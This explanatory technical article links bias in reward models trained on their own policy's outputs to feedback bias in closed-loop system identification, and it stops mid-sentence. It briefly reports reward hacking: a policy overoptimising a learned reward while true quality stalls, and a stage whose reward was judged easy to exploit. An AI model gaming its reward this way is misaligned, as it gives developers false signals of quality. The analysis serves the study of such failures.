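# Bias in Reward Models Trained on Data from the Policy They Steer

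## What is a reward model, and why does its training data come from the policy?

A reward model is a statistical model that estimates, as a number, how highly a human judge would rate a piece of text. Developers use these numbers to train large language models for qualities that no simple rule can check, such as helpfulness or tone. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has been a standard step in turning a text predictor into an assistant since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

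The reward model learns from judgements of sample texts, which usually come from the same language model it will later help to train. Each round of training changes what the language model writes, so the reward model's present errors influence its future data. Since the 1970s, control engineers have studied a similar circularity that arises when they estimate how a machine behaves from records taken while a controller was running it.

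### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model receives a prompt, $x$, and produces a response, $y$. The same prompt can yield many responses, each with some probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or another AI model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that this format is preferred because people can often pick the better of two answers where they would struggle to write an ideal one. Asking for scores out of ten is also a problem, since different people use the scale differently.

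To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Write $y_i^+$ for the winner and $y_i^-$ for the loser of comparison $i$. The log-likelihood of the data is then

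$$L(r) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

and fitting a reward model means searching for the function $r$ that makes this sum as large as possible. In practice $r$ is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

Because only differences enter the formula, the data cannot fix the level of the rewards. Add any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, and the difference stays the same:

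$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Scores of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. A method that needs a definite reward level has to impose one. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) does this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed distribution of responses. Because of the same cancellation, if an attribute adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, comparing them doesn't show how large that amount is.

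### From scores to a trained policy

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to earn high scores from it. They do not let the policy go wherever the scores lead, because the reward model is only an estimate. The standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

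The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A shift $c(x)$ multiplies every response by the same factor and so disappears into $Z(x)$, which is why the undetermined level does no harm here.

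An error in the difference between two responses' rewards does change the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, overestimating the gap by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e$, or about 2.7, and overestimating it by 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Developers can't compute $Z(x)$ for real text because it sums over every possible response, so they approach the solution step by step with reinforcement learning, which samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well.

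Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, which equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### One turn of the loop

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale Google DeepMind experiment in which a policy supplied its reward model's training data. The policy, which had nine billion parameters, generated sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the algorithm picked two responses at random and sent them to a judge. It used the 64 judgements to update the reward model once. The updated reward model then scored the responses, and the algorithm used those scores to update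 the policy. The updated policy generated responses to the next 64 prompts, and the process repeated.

The responses could come from anywhere, including public collections of comparisons, but using the policy's own helps make the reward model accurate on the responses it will have to score. A reward model fitted to one distribution of responses may score another inaccurately, and optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that were rare or absent in the data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, adds that models phrase things differently, so comparisons of outputs from a closely related model are more useful than comparisons of outputs from an unrelated one. He also concedes that the need for such data "is not well documented".

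Developers differ in how often they go back for new judgements. Asghari and colleagues ran the main options side by side:

- In offline collection, the initial policy generates all the responses. The developers fit the reward model once and then optimise the policy against it.
- In iterated collection, the latest policy generates a large new batch at intervals, here every 25,600 comparisons. The team then refitted the reward model and retrained the policy from their starting points, using all the data so far.
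- In fully online collection, both models change a little after every small batch, here 64 comparisons.

Iterated and online collection both outperformed offline collection for the same number of judgements. Asghari and colleagues matched the performance of 200,000 offline judgements with fewer than 20,000 online ones, but this online version also chose the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain, so the gain cannot be attributed to fresh sampling alone. Online training also collapsed after some number of batches until the team added a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal.

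### What current pipelines do

Developers use all three forms of collection, though the largest companies keep much of what they do private. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

Offline collection is common in published recipes. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes Olmo 3, an open model released in December 2025, as one pass through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed. In Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), fresh responses are sampled from the policy throughout the RLHF stage, but a fixed, publicly available reward model scores them and nobody supplies new judgements. The policy's training is therefore online while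 the reward model's data stays offline, a difference the word "on-policy" can easily obscure. The team placed this stage last of eight because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit.

Iterated collection suits human annotation, which vendors deliver in weekly batches. Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds in 2024. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series for Meta's social chatbots, with fifteen generations of a model and new user conversations and annotations in each cycle. Seven of the eight publicly released versions raised user engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high figure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this kind of repeated updating as normal for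 production systems.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is close to the fully online end. It trains its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions with the current version and releases a new version about every five hours. For its code suggestions, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. In both cases, the training signal comes from what users do with the output, whereas a textbook RLHF system would ask people to compare outputs.

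A growing part of training has no such loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or agentic work, because a checker can supply the reward. Several leading 2026 recipes, including DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, end by training one model to match the word-by-word probabilities of a set of specialist models. Developers still use reward models fitted to comparisons, mainly for open-ended quality, where no checker exists.

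### Four words for error

Statisticians distinguish several ways an estimate can be wrong. Suppose the true reward gap between responses A and B is 1, so a sound judge picks A 73% of the time. A developer estimates the gap from 100 independent judgements.

Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one data set to another. With 100 judgements, the standard deviation is about 0.23, so estimates of 0.8 or 1.2 are common. With 10,000 judgements, it falls to 0.023. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. With 100 judgements, the average is about 1.01, a bias of 0.01 that shrinks toward zero as the data grow. An estimate that converges on the truth as the data grow is called consistent.

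Now suppose that in one judgement out of five, the judge picks the longer response without reading either, and that A is longer. A then wins 78% of the time, and the estimated gap settles at 1.29. More data would only make the developer more certain of this wrong number. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human judgements have high noise and low bias, while AI judgements have low noise and high bias. He presents it as folklore, but it explains why cheap AI labels can reduce the noise without fixing the bias, which is the larger problem.

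A reward model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. For example, judges might prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to a third response, C, 73% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. Bradley-Terry cannot represent this, because the two gaps of 1 must add up to a gap of 2, while an even split requires a gap of 0. Given equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit puts the gap between A and B at 0.32. If the developer never compares A with C, the best fit puts the gap between A and B at 1 and predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Under misspecification, the fitted gaps therefore depend on which pairs are in the data, and in RLHF the policy determines those pairs. Misspecification is also a concern with real judges. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,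 cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known projects, and argue that one reward function cannot represent people who want different things.

### Gold reward models

When humans judge responses, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can't measure how far an estimate is from it. Experimenters can instead replace the human judge with a large reward model, called the gold reward model. They train a smaller reward model on its judgements, train the policy on the smaller model's scores, and check the policy's responses against the gold score. This lets them observe overoptimisation, the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

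Asghari and colleagues built their judge this way, from a model much larger than the policy, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The judge computes two rewards, converts them into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and uses that probability to make a random choice. Such a judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly, its errors are independent, and its preferences don't change because of what it has read. Experiments with such a judge can reveal a reward model's failures on inputs far from its training data, but they exclude several ways human judges might go wrong.

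### The joint-training problem

Casper and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing a reward model's training data. A reward model trained only on offline data is likely to misjudge responses from a changed policy. If developers instead gather judgements on the policy's own samples, the data begin to reflect the reward model's mistakes. Features it overvalues become steadily more common in the data, and features it undervalues disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they become hard to correct once the policy no longer produces varied alternatives.

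This argument has no experiment of its own to support it. Casper and colleagues also class the problem as "tractable", meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with it. Overestimates look easier to correct than underestimates, because an overestimated feature spreads through the data and gives judges more chances to mark it down, while an underestimated one disappears and leaves them nothing to judge. But an overestimate can also persist. Once both responses in every pair have the feature, its value cancels from the difference, and the judges' choices no longer provide evidence about it.

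Five separate problems can arise in such a loop, and they need different remedies. First, errors may be correlated, because a judge's mistake persists and the policy adapts to it, which links the features of later responses to the error in later judgements. Second, sampling may be adaptive, so that a response type that was unlucky in its first few judgements gets too few more to recover. Third, exploration may be missing, so that the policy never produces the responses that would reveal a better alternative. Fourth, the policy may have moved away from the data, into regions where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Fifth, the policy may change its judges, so that the preferences the reward model is meant to estimate shift during training.

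## Why does feedback bias the estimate of a controlled plant?

Control engineers met the first of these problems, correlated errors, in systems as simple as a heated room. The room is the plant, the system whose behaviour the engineer wants to estimate. Its input is the heater's power and its output is the temperature. The thermostat is the controller, which sets the input according to past outputs. On a cold day the thermostat turns the heating up, but the room may still end up cooler than usual. An engineer who plots a winter's room temperatures against heating power could therefore find that more heating goes with a colder room, even though the heater works properly. Cold weather both cools the room directly and raises the heating through the thermostat, so the plot mixes the weather's effect on the room with the heater's.

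Engineers often can't remedy this by switching the controller off and varying the input freely, which makes the system open-loop. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) mention plants that are unstable without control and plants whose feedback is impossible to remove, but suggest that the most common reason is that the data come from normal operation, when the controller is on. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976), a survey of the early work on such data, says there had been "some confusion" about whether identification could succeed at all, because several common methods fail under feedback while others do not.

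### How past noise gets into the input

Three equations describe the loop:

$$y = Gu + v, \qquad v = He, \qquad u = r - Fy.$$

The input $u$ and the output $y$ are sequences of values over time. The noise $v$ is everything else that affects the output, such as the weather. Engineers model it as a filtered version of white noise $e$, whose values are drawn independently at each step. The reference signal $r$ is an outside input independent of the noise, such as a person changing the thermostat's setting. The plant $G$, the controller $F$ and the noise filter $H$ each turn one sequence into another by taking a weighted sum of present and past values.

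Substituting the plant's equation into the controller's gives

$$u = r - F(Gu + v) \;\Rightarrow\; (1+GF)\,u = r - Fv,$$

and hence

$$u = S(r - Fv), \qquad y = S(Gr + v), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+GF}.$$

Without a controller, $F = 0$ and the input is just the reference signal. A controller adds the term $-SFv$, which is noise fed back through the loop, so the input becomes correlated with the noise in the output. Statisticians call this correlation endogeneity, and most simple estimation methods assume it is absent. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) describes it as one of the central problems of the field.

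How much feedback biases the estimate depends on timing. A real loop has a delay somewhere, since a controller can't respond to an output that hasn't happened yet. If the delay is in the controller, $u(t)$ depends on $v(t-1)$ and earlier noise but not on $v(t)$. When the noise is white, its past values don't help predict its present value, so $u(t)$ and $v(t)$ are uncorrelated and an ordinary regression of output on input is safe. But if yesterday's cold tends to continue today, the heating that the thermostat added because of yesterday's cold will tend to coincide with today's cold, so $u(t)$ and $v(t)$ are correlated. Engineers call this kind of persistent error, which is correlated over time, coloured noise.

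### Measuring the controller by mistake

Some methods, including spectral analysis, fail even when the noise is white. Spectral analysis is a standard way to estimate a plant in open loop. It splits the signals into sine waves and compares output with input at each frequency. At a given frequency, a filter such as $G$ multiplies a wave by a complex number, whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the shift in timing. In open loop, $\Phi_{yu}/\Phi_u$ equals $G$, where $\Phi_u$ is the power of $u$ at that frequency and $\Phi_{yu}$ is the cross-spectrum, the average product of the output's wave and the complex conjugate of the input's wave.

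The closed-loop equations give a different answer. Because $r$ and $v$ are independent, their cross terms average to zero, leaving

$$\Phi_{yu} = |S|^2\,(G\Phi_r - F^*\Phi_v), \qquad \Phi_u = |S|^2\,(\Phi_r + |F|^2\Phi_v),$$

where $F^*$ is the complex conjugate of $F$. The estimate therefore converges to

$$\hat G \;\to\; \frac{G\,\Phi_r - F^*\,\Phi_v}{\Phi_r + |F|^2\,\Phi_v}.$$

Enqvist's lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, have a minus sign in this denominator, but his expression for the input's power shows that it should be a plus.

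The limit is easier to read as a weighted average:

$$\hat G \;\to\; w\,G + (1-w)\left(-\frac{1}{F}\right), \qquad w = \frac{\Phi_r}{\Phi_r + |F|^2\Phi_v}.$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the input's power that comes from the reference signal. If the reference supplies all of it, the engineer recovers the plant. If there is no reference signal, $w = 0$ and $u = -Fy$ holds exactly at every moment, so comparing the two signals gives $y = -u/F$. The estimate is then $-1/F$, the controller's inverse with its sign reversed, so the engineer has measured the controller instead of the plant. Suppose a thermostat adds 2 kilowatts for every degree the room falls below its target. Then $-1/F$ is $-0.5$, and each extra kilowatt appears to cool the room by half a degree.

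This is the first example in the survey by Gustavsson and colleagues, who credit it to several earlier authors. They attribute it to methods that do not require causes to come before effects. Spectral analysis compares the output with both earlier and later inputs, and the later inputs are the controller's responses to that output. A model in which only present and past inputs can affect the output excludes $-1/F$ whenever the controller has a delay, but it can still be badly biased.

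### A plant with one unknown number

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let

$$y(t) = b\,u(t) + v(t), \qquad u(t) = r(t) - 0.5\,y(t-1), \qquad v(t) = e(t) + 0.8\,e(t-1),$$

with $b = 1$ and white noise $e$ of variance 1. The engineer knows the form of the plant and wants only $b$. Least squares, which picks the $b$ that minimises the average squared difference between $y(t)$ and $b\,u(t)$, converges to

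$$\hat b \;\to\; \frac{E[yu]}{E[u^2]} = b + \frac{E[uv]}{E[u^2]}.$$

The numerator of the bias comes from $e(t-1)$, the one shock that the input and the noise share. The output $y(t-1)$ contains $e(t-1)$, so $u(t)$ contains $-0.5\,e(t-1)$, while $v(t)$ contains $0.8\,e(t-1)$. The average product of these terms is $-0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.4$. The denominator is the variance of the input, which is 0.28 from the noise plus $\tfrac{4}{3}$ times the variance of $r$, if $r$ is white.

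| Variance of reference signal | Variance of input | Estimate of $b$ converges to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 13.61 | 0.97 |

With no reference signal, even the sign of the estimate is wrong. A stronger reference signal shrinks the bias because it increases the input's variance without adding to the input's covariance with the noise. If the noise is white, the 0.8 becomes zero, so the covariance and the bias are zero in every row.

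The biased estimate is also the better predictor inside the loop. With no reference signal, predicting $y(t)$ as $-0.43\,u(t)$ gives an average squared error of 1.07, while using the true value, $b = 1$, gives 1.64. A high input at time $t$ means that the previous output was low, so the noise was probably low and probably still is. The least-squares estimate includes this correlation between input and noise, which improves predictions as long as the same controller is running. If the engineer disconnects the controller and sets the input at random with variance 1, the biased model's error rises to 3.68, while the true model's stays at 1.64. Testing on fresh data from the same loop would therefore have favoured the biased estimate.

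Spectral analysis can get the sign of the gain wrong even with a reference signal. In this example, suppose the reference signal has variance 1. At frequency zero (the slowest variations), the noise has power $1.8^2 = 3.24$ and the controller multiplies power by 0.25, so the noise contributes 0.81 to the input's power and the reference supplies $1/1.81$, or 55%, of the total. The estimate is 55% of the true gain, 1, plus 45% of the controller's inverse, $-2$, or about $-0.34$.

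### What determines the size of the bias

Least squares in this example is a special case of a more general procedure, the direct prediction-error method. The engineer chooses a model of the plant, $G_\theta$, and a model of the noise, $H_\theta$, and adjusts their parameters $\theta$ until one-step-ahead predictions of the output have the smallest average squared error. The method is direct because it uses the recorded inputs and outputs as if they came from an open loop. It needs neither the controller's equation nor the reference signal. The prediction error is

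$$\varepsilon = e + H_\theta^{-1}\big[(G - G_\theta)\,u + (H - H_\theta)\,e\big].$$

The first term, $e(t)$, is the new shock, which no model can predict. Because the loop has a delay, everything in the brackets is independent of that shock and can only add to the average squared error. The error is therefore smallest when the bracketed part is zero, and the true plant and true noise model make it zero with or without feedback.

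Suppose, however, that the engineer has fixed $H_\theta$ at something wrong, such as white noise. Then $(H - H_\theta)e$ doesn't vanish. In closed loop, the input contains past shocks, so a wrong $G_\theta$ can cancel part of that remainder, and minimising the error selects this wrong plant. Following this through at each frequency gives the formula in Enqvist's slides for the bias $B$, where the fitted plant approximates $G + B$:

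$$|B|^2 = \frac{\lambda}{\Phi_u}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u}\cdot|H - H_\theta|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the variance of $e$, and $\Phi_u^e$ is the part of the input's power that comes from noise through the feedback. The first factor compares the noise with the input, the second is the share of the input due to feedback, and the third is the error in the noise model. Because the factors multiply, the bias is zero if any of them is zero.

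In an open loop the feedback share is zero, so a crude noise model does not bias the estimate of the plant. Galrinho, Rojas and Hjalmarsson (2017) point out that this is no longer true when the data come from a closed loop. Engineers who have had good results assuming white noise can therefore get a biased estimate when they use the same method on closed-loop data.

In the numerical example, at frequency zero with a reference variance of 1, the noise-to-input ratio is 1.24, the feedback share is 0.45 and the squared error of a white-noise model is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Their product is 0.36, and the size of the bias is its square root, 0.60, which pulls the estimated gain from 1 towards 0.40. Raising the reference variance to 10 divides each of the first two factors by about six, and the bias falls to 0.10. A model with a single constant $b$ can't match the bias at every frequency, so the fit averages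 the bias across frequencies, weighted by the input's power. This produces the values in the table.

### When the direct method gets the right answer

Even with feedback, the direct method is consistent if the data are informative, for example because the reference signal varies enough, and the model can reproduce both the true plant and the true noise. The usual technical assumptions also apply, including a stable loop with a delay.

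In the numerical example, the engineer can meet the second condition by adding one parameter, $c$, for the noise: $v(t) = e(t) + c\,e(t-1)$. With no reference signal, the output then obeys

$$y(t) + 0.5\,b\,y(t-1) = e(t) + c\,e(t-1).$$

The data determine the two coefficients, 0.5 and 0.8, so the method recovers $b = 1$ and $c = 0.8$. Least squares gave $b = -0.43$ on the same data.

Enqvist shows the same contrast using 10,000 simulated samples from a simple plant under an ordinary industrial controller. A model with the right plant order but a white-noise assumption gave a visibly biased estimate. A model that also had the right noise order was accurate. A very flexible model with about 150 coefficients was nearly as accurate, and he did not need to know the correct orders to use it.

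Researchers disagree about how often engineers can meet this condition in practice. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, argue that many real disturbances are too complicated for any noise model with a finite number of parameters, so direct methods are often inconsistent in practice. Enqvist's answer would be to let the number of parameters grow with the data, since a large enough model can approximate any linear plant and noise as closely as desired. Both positions can be right, because the guarantee for growing models requires far more data than parameters. An engineer with a short record has to choose between a small model that may be biased and a large one whose estimates vary widely. Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018), in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures*, note that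 a model with too few parameters converges to whatever predicts best, which is generally not the true system.

Feedback also has a cost in precision, even where there is no bias. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, studied flexible models that estimate both the plant and the noise. They found that only the part of the input that comes from the reference signal reduces the variance of the plant estimate:

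$$\mathrm{var}(\hat G) \approx \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{\Phi_v}{\Phi_u}\left(1 + \frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u^r}\right),$$

where $n$ is the model's order, $N$ the number of data points and $\Phi_u^r$ the input power due to the reference. If feedback and reference contribute equally to the input, the variance is twice what the same input power would give in open loop. If the engineer somehow knew the noise model exactly, all of the input would help, but Gevers and colleagues call that case unrealistic. A good controller makes matters worse. Abdalmoaty and Smith show that estimates are poorest at the frequencies where control works best, because there the controller cancels most of the variation that an engineer could have learned from.

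Closed-loop data can still be preferable to open-loop data. In practice, experiments are often limited by how much the output may vary, since a factory has to keep its product consistent. Gustavsson and colleagues compared experiments with the same output variance and found that open-loop ones were not necessarily more accurate. In a first-order example they worked out in full, the most accurate experiment included feedback. Gevers and colleagues add that closed-loop data can be better for designing a new controller that depends on both the plant and the noise.

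### When two plants fit equally well

With no reference signal, $\Phi_u^r$ is zero and the variance formula gives an infinite variance, yet the example with one unknown plant number still recovered $b$ because the engineer knew so much about the plant in advance. With one more unknown, the data may no longer determine the answer, in which case the plant is not identifiable. This failure is separate from the bias caused by persistent noise, and it can occur even with white noise and a correct model.

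Gustavsson and colleagues give the standard illustration as their Example 2.2. The plant and controller are

$$y(t) + a\,y(t-1) = b\,u(t-1) + e(t), \qquad u(t) = g\,y(t),$$

so $g$ plays the part of $-F$. There is no reference signal. Since $u(t-1) - g\,y(t-1)$ is always zero, the engineer can add any multiple $\gamma$ of it to the right-hand side without changing anything. Moving the terms in $y$ to the left gives

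$$y(t) + (a + \gamma g)\,y(t-1) = (b + \gamma)\,u(t-1) + e(t).$$

The parameters $a + \gamma g$ and $b + \gamma$ therefore fit exactly as well as $a$ and $b$, for every value of $\gamma$.

Take $a = -0.8$, $b = 0.5$, $g = -0.6$ and $\gamma = 1$. The true plant is

$$y(t) = 0.8\,y(t-1) + 0.5\,u(t-1) + e(t),$$

and the alternative, with parameters $-1.4$ and $1.5$, is

$$y(t) = 1.4\,y(t-1) + 1.5\,u(t-1) + e(t).$$

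With the controller on, the coefficient on the previous output is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ for the true plant and $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$ for the alternative. Both reduce to $y(t) = 0.5\,y(t-1) + e(t)$, so the same shocks produce identical records. With the controller off, disturbances shrink by 20% at each step in the true plant but grow by 40% in the alternative, so an engineer who chose the alternative would think a stable plant was unstable.

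Knowing $g$ doesn't help, because the records already show it. Beyond that, the records give the engineer only one number, 0.5, which isn't enough to find both $a$ and $b$. The engineer could find $b$ by learning $a$ from another source or by changing the controller partway through the experiment, which is one of several ways engineers vary the input. A cleverer estimator wouldn't help. Gustavsson and colleagues note that if the maximum likelihood method can't identify the plant, no other method based on the same inputs and outputs will.

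A more complicated controller sometimes resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the controller above responds one step later, so that $u(t) = -0.6\,y(t-1)$. The loop becomes

$$y(t) = 0.8\,y(t-1) - 0.3\,y(t-2) + e(t),$$

which exposes two numbers. The engineer reads off $a = -0.8$, divides $-0.3$ by $-0.6$ and gets $b = 0.5$.

That calculation depends on knowing that the plant's output does not depend directly on $y(t-2)$. A second plant, in which the input has no effect and the term $-0.3\,y(t-2)$ belongs to the plant itself, would generate the same records under the same controller. Only outside knowledge of the plant's structure can rule out this second plant.

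Example 2.3 in the survey generalizes this. When the controller is linear, noise-free and unchanging, and there is no reference signal, $u + Fy$ is zero throughout the experiment. The engineer can therefore add $L(u + Fy)$ to the plant's equation for any filter $L$, and each choice of $L$ gives a different plant that produces the same data. Whether the engineer's model singles out the right one depends on the plant's true order, which the engineer can't determine from the data either. All of these plants leave the same white prediction errors, so they all pass the usual checks on a fitted model, and the engineer can't tell from the records alone that identification has failed.

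### The same failures in neural networks

The formulas above assume linear plants, but both kinds of failure also appear when engineers model a nonlinear plant with a neural network. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot as a point mass with nonlinear drag, which a controller pushed towards a target. They trained networks on 200 runs of 100 steps each, using noisy measurements of position but none of velocity. The noise was strongly persistent, with each value retaining more than 90% of the previous one.

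The most informative comparison is between two networks of the same design. One took the recorded input, as the direct method does, and the other took the reference signal, an indirect approach that keeps the noise out of the network's input. The team tested both on noise-free data, with and without the controller connected. A score of 100 means a perfect fit, and a score of zero means the network did no better than predicting the average position.

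| Network's input | Noise level | Score with controller | Score without controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded input | 0.1 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| Recorded input | 2 | 87.8 | −7.0 |
| Reference signal | 0.1 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| Reference signal | 2 | 82.7 | 60.9 |

At the higher noise level, the direct network was useless without the controller but scored higher than the competing model with the controller connected. The same thing happened in the one-parameter example, where the wrong value of $b$ predicted better inside the loop. The direct network's errors also had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual noise, which suggests that the network had learned some of the noise as if it were part of the robot's dynamics.

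Feedback doesn't account for every poor score in the study. The team also trained a more conventional network by simulating the whole loop from the reference signal, which likewise kept the recorded noise out of its input. At the higher noise level, this network scored −86.1 without the controller, worse than the −36.2 of a similar network trained on the recorded input. The choice of network also affects the score, so the comparison within one design is better evidence for feedback bias. The main weakness of that comparison is that the published spread describes variation between test runs, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the team retrained the networks.

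In a separate set of runs, Meroi and colleagues removed the noise and weakened the reference signal. When the reference signal had a standard deviation of 1, the direct network scored 95.3 with the controller and −27.6 without it. There was no noise to cause a bias, but the input was almost entirely the controller's response to the output, much as in Example 2.2, and many different models of the robot would have fitted the records about equally well. When the team raised the standard deviation to 5, the score without the controller rose to 78.9.

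## Does the same bias arise when a reward model learns from its own policy's outputs?

It can, but only when errors in the judgements persist (coloured noise, as before) and the policy's later responses depend on those errors. If each judgement's error is unrelated to earlier ones (white noise), a reward model can still converge on the judge's preferences, even when its own earlier estimates helped to select the responses it learns from.

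### The judge as the plant

A developer who fits a reward model wants to know how the judge responds to text, just as an engineer wants to know how the plant responds to its inputs. The judge therefore corresponds to the plant, and the other correspondences follow from that.

| Control loop | Online RLHF |
|---|---|
| Plant | Judge |
| Input | Prompt and pair of responses |
| Output | Judgement |
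| Noise | Anything else that sways the judgement |
| Controller | Policy, which past judgements have shaped through the reward model |
| Reference signal | Random choice of prompts and random sampling of responses |

The loop has the delay that the direct method needs, because the policy writes its responses before anyone judges them.

Some differences from the control problem help the developer. An engineer may have to infer from records what a controller was doing, while a developer can compute the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of every response the policy gave. Sampling from the policy also adds random variation at every step, which a thermostat with no reference signal lacks. The judge, who takes the place of the plant, also has much less memory than a room. A room stays warm after the heater goes off, so its temperature depends on many past inputs, but a judge comparing two answers reacts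 mostly to those answers. The judge is therefore close to a fixed function of the current input, and memory enters the loop mainly through the errors and the policy.

A comparison gives less information than a thermometer reading because it has only two possible answers. Control engineers have also studied sensors with this one-bit output. *Identification and Adaptation with Binary-Valued Observations under Non-Persistent Excitation Condition* (Zhang, Zhao and Guo, 2021) considers a plant $y = \phi^\top\theta + v$ whose sensor shows only whether $y$ is above a threshold. If $\phi$ is the difference between two responses' features, the threshold is zero and the noise $v$ has a logistic distribution, the sensor reads "above" with probability $\sigma(\phi^\top\theta)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model of a comparison between the two responses.

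### Why fresh errors do no lasting harm

Take a linear reward model, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ holds features that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and the survey by Liu and colleagues gives its length as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For comparison $t$, let $z_t$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is then

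$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_t \big(Y_t - \sigma(\theta^\top z_t)\big)\, z_t .$$

The maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ at which this gradient is zero. For the estimate to converge on the true parameter $\theta_*$, the gradient at $\theta_*$ should also average to zero.

Write $\varepsilon_t = Y_t - \sigma(\theta_*^\top z_t)$ for the judgement's error at the true parameter, and $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ for everything that happened before comparison $t$. An error is fresh if the past doesn't help to predict it once the responses are known:

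$$E[\varepsilon_t \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, z_t] = 0.$$

The policy may have used every past judgement to produce the two responses. But by the time the judge sees them, $z_t$ is a fixed vector, so it comes outside the expectation:

$$E[\varepsilon_t z_t \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, z_t] = z_t\,E[\varepsilon_t \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, z_t] = 0.$$

Every term of the gradient therefore has mean zero, whatever rule selected the responses.

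The terms are uncorrelated, although they are not independent, since an early error can influence which responses come later. For $s<t$, the product $\varepsilon_s z_s^\top z_t\,\varepsilon_t$ averages to zero because everything in it except $\varepsilon_t$ is fixed before judgement $t$. The sum of the terms is a martingale, and its variance is the sum of the separate variances, as it would be for independent data. After $T$ comparisons, the average gradient at the truth is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

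A small gradient at the truth isn't enough by itself, because the likelihood could be flat there. Near $\theta_*$, the estimation error is approximately

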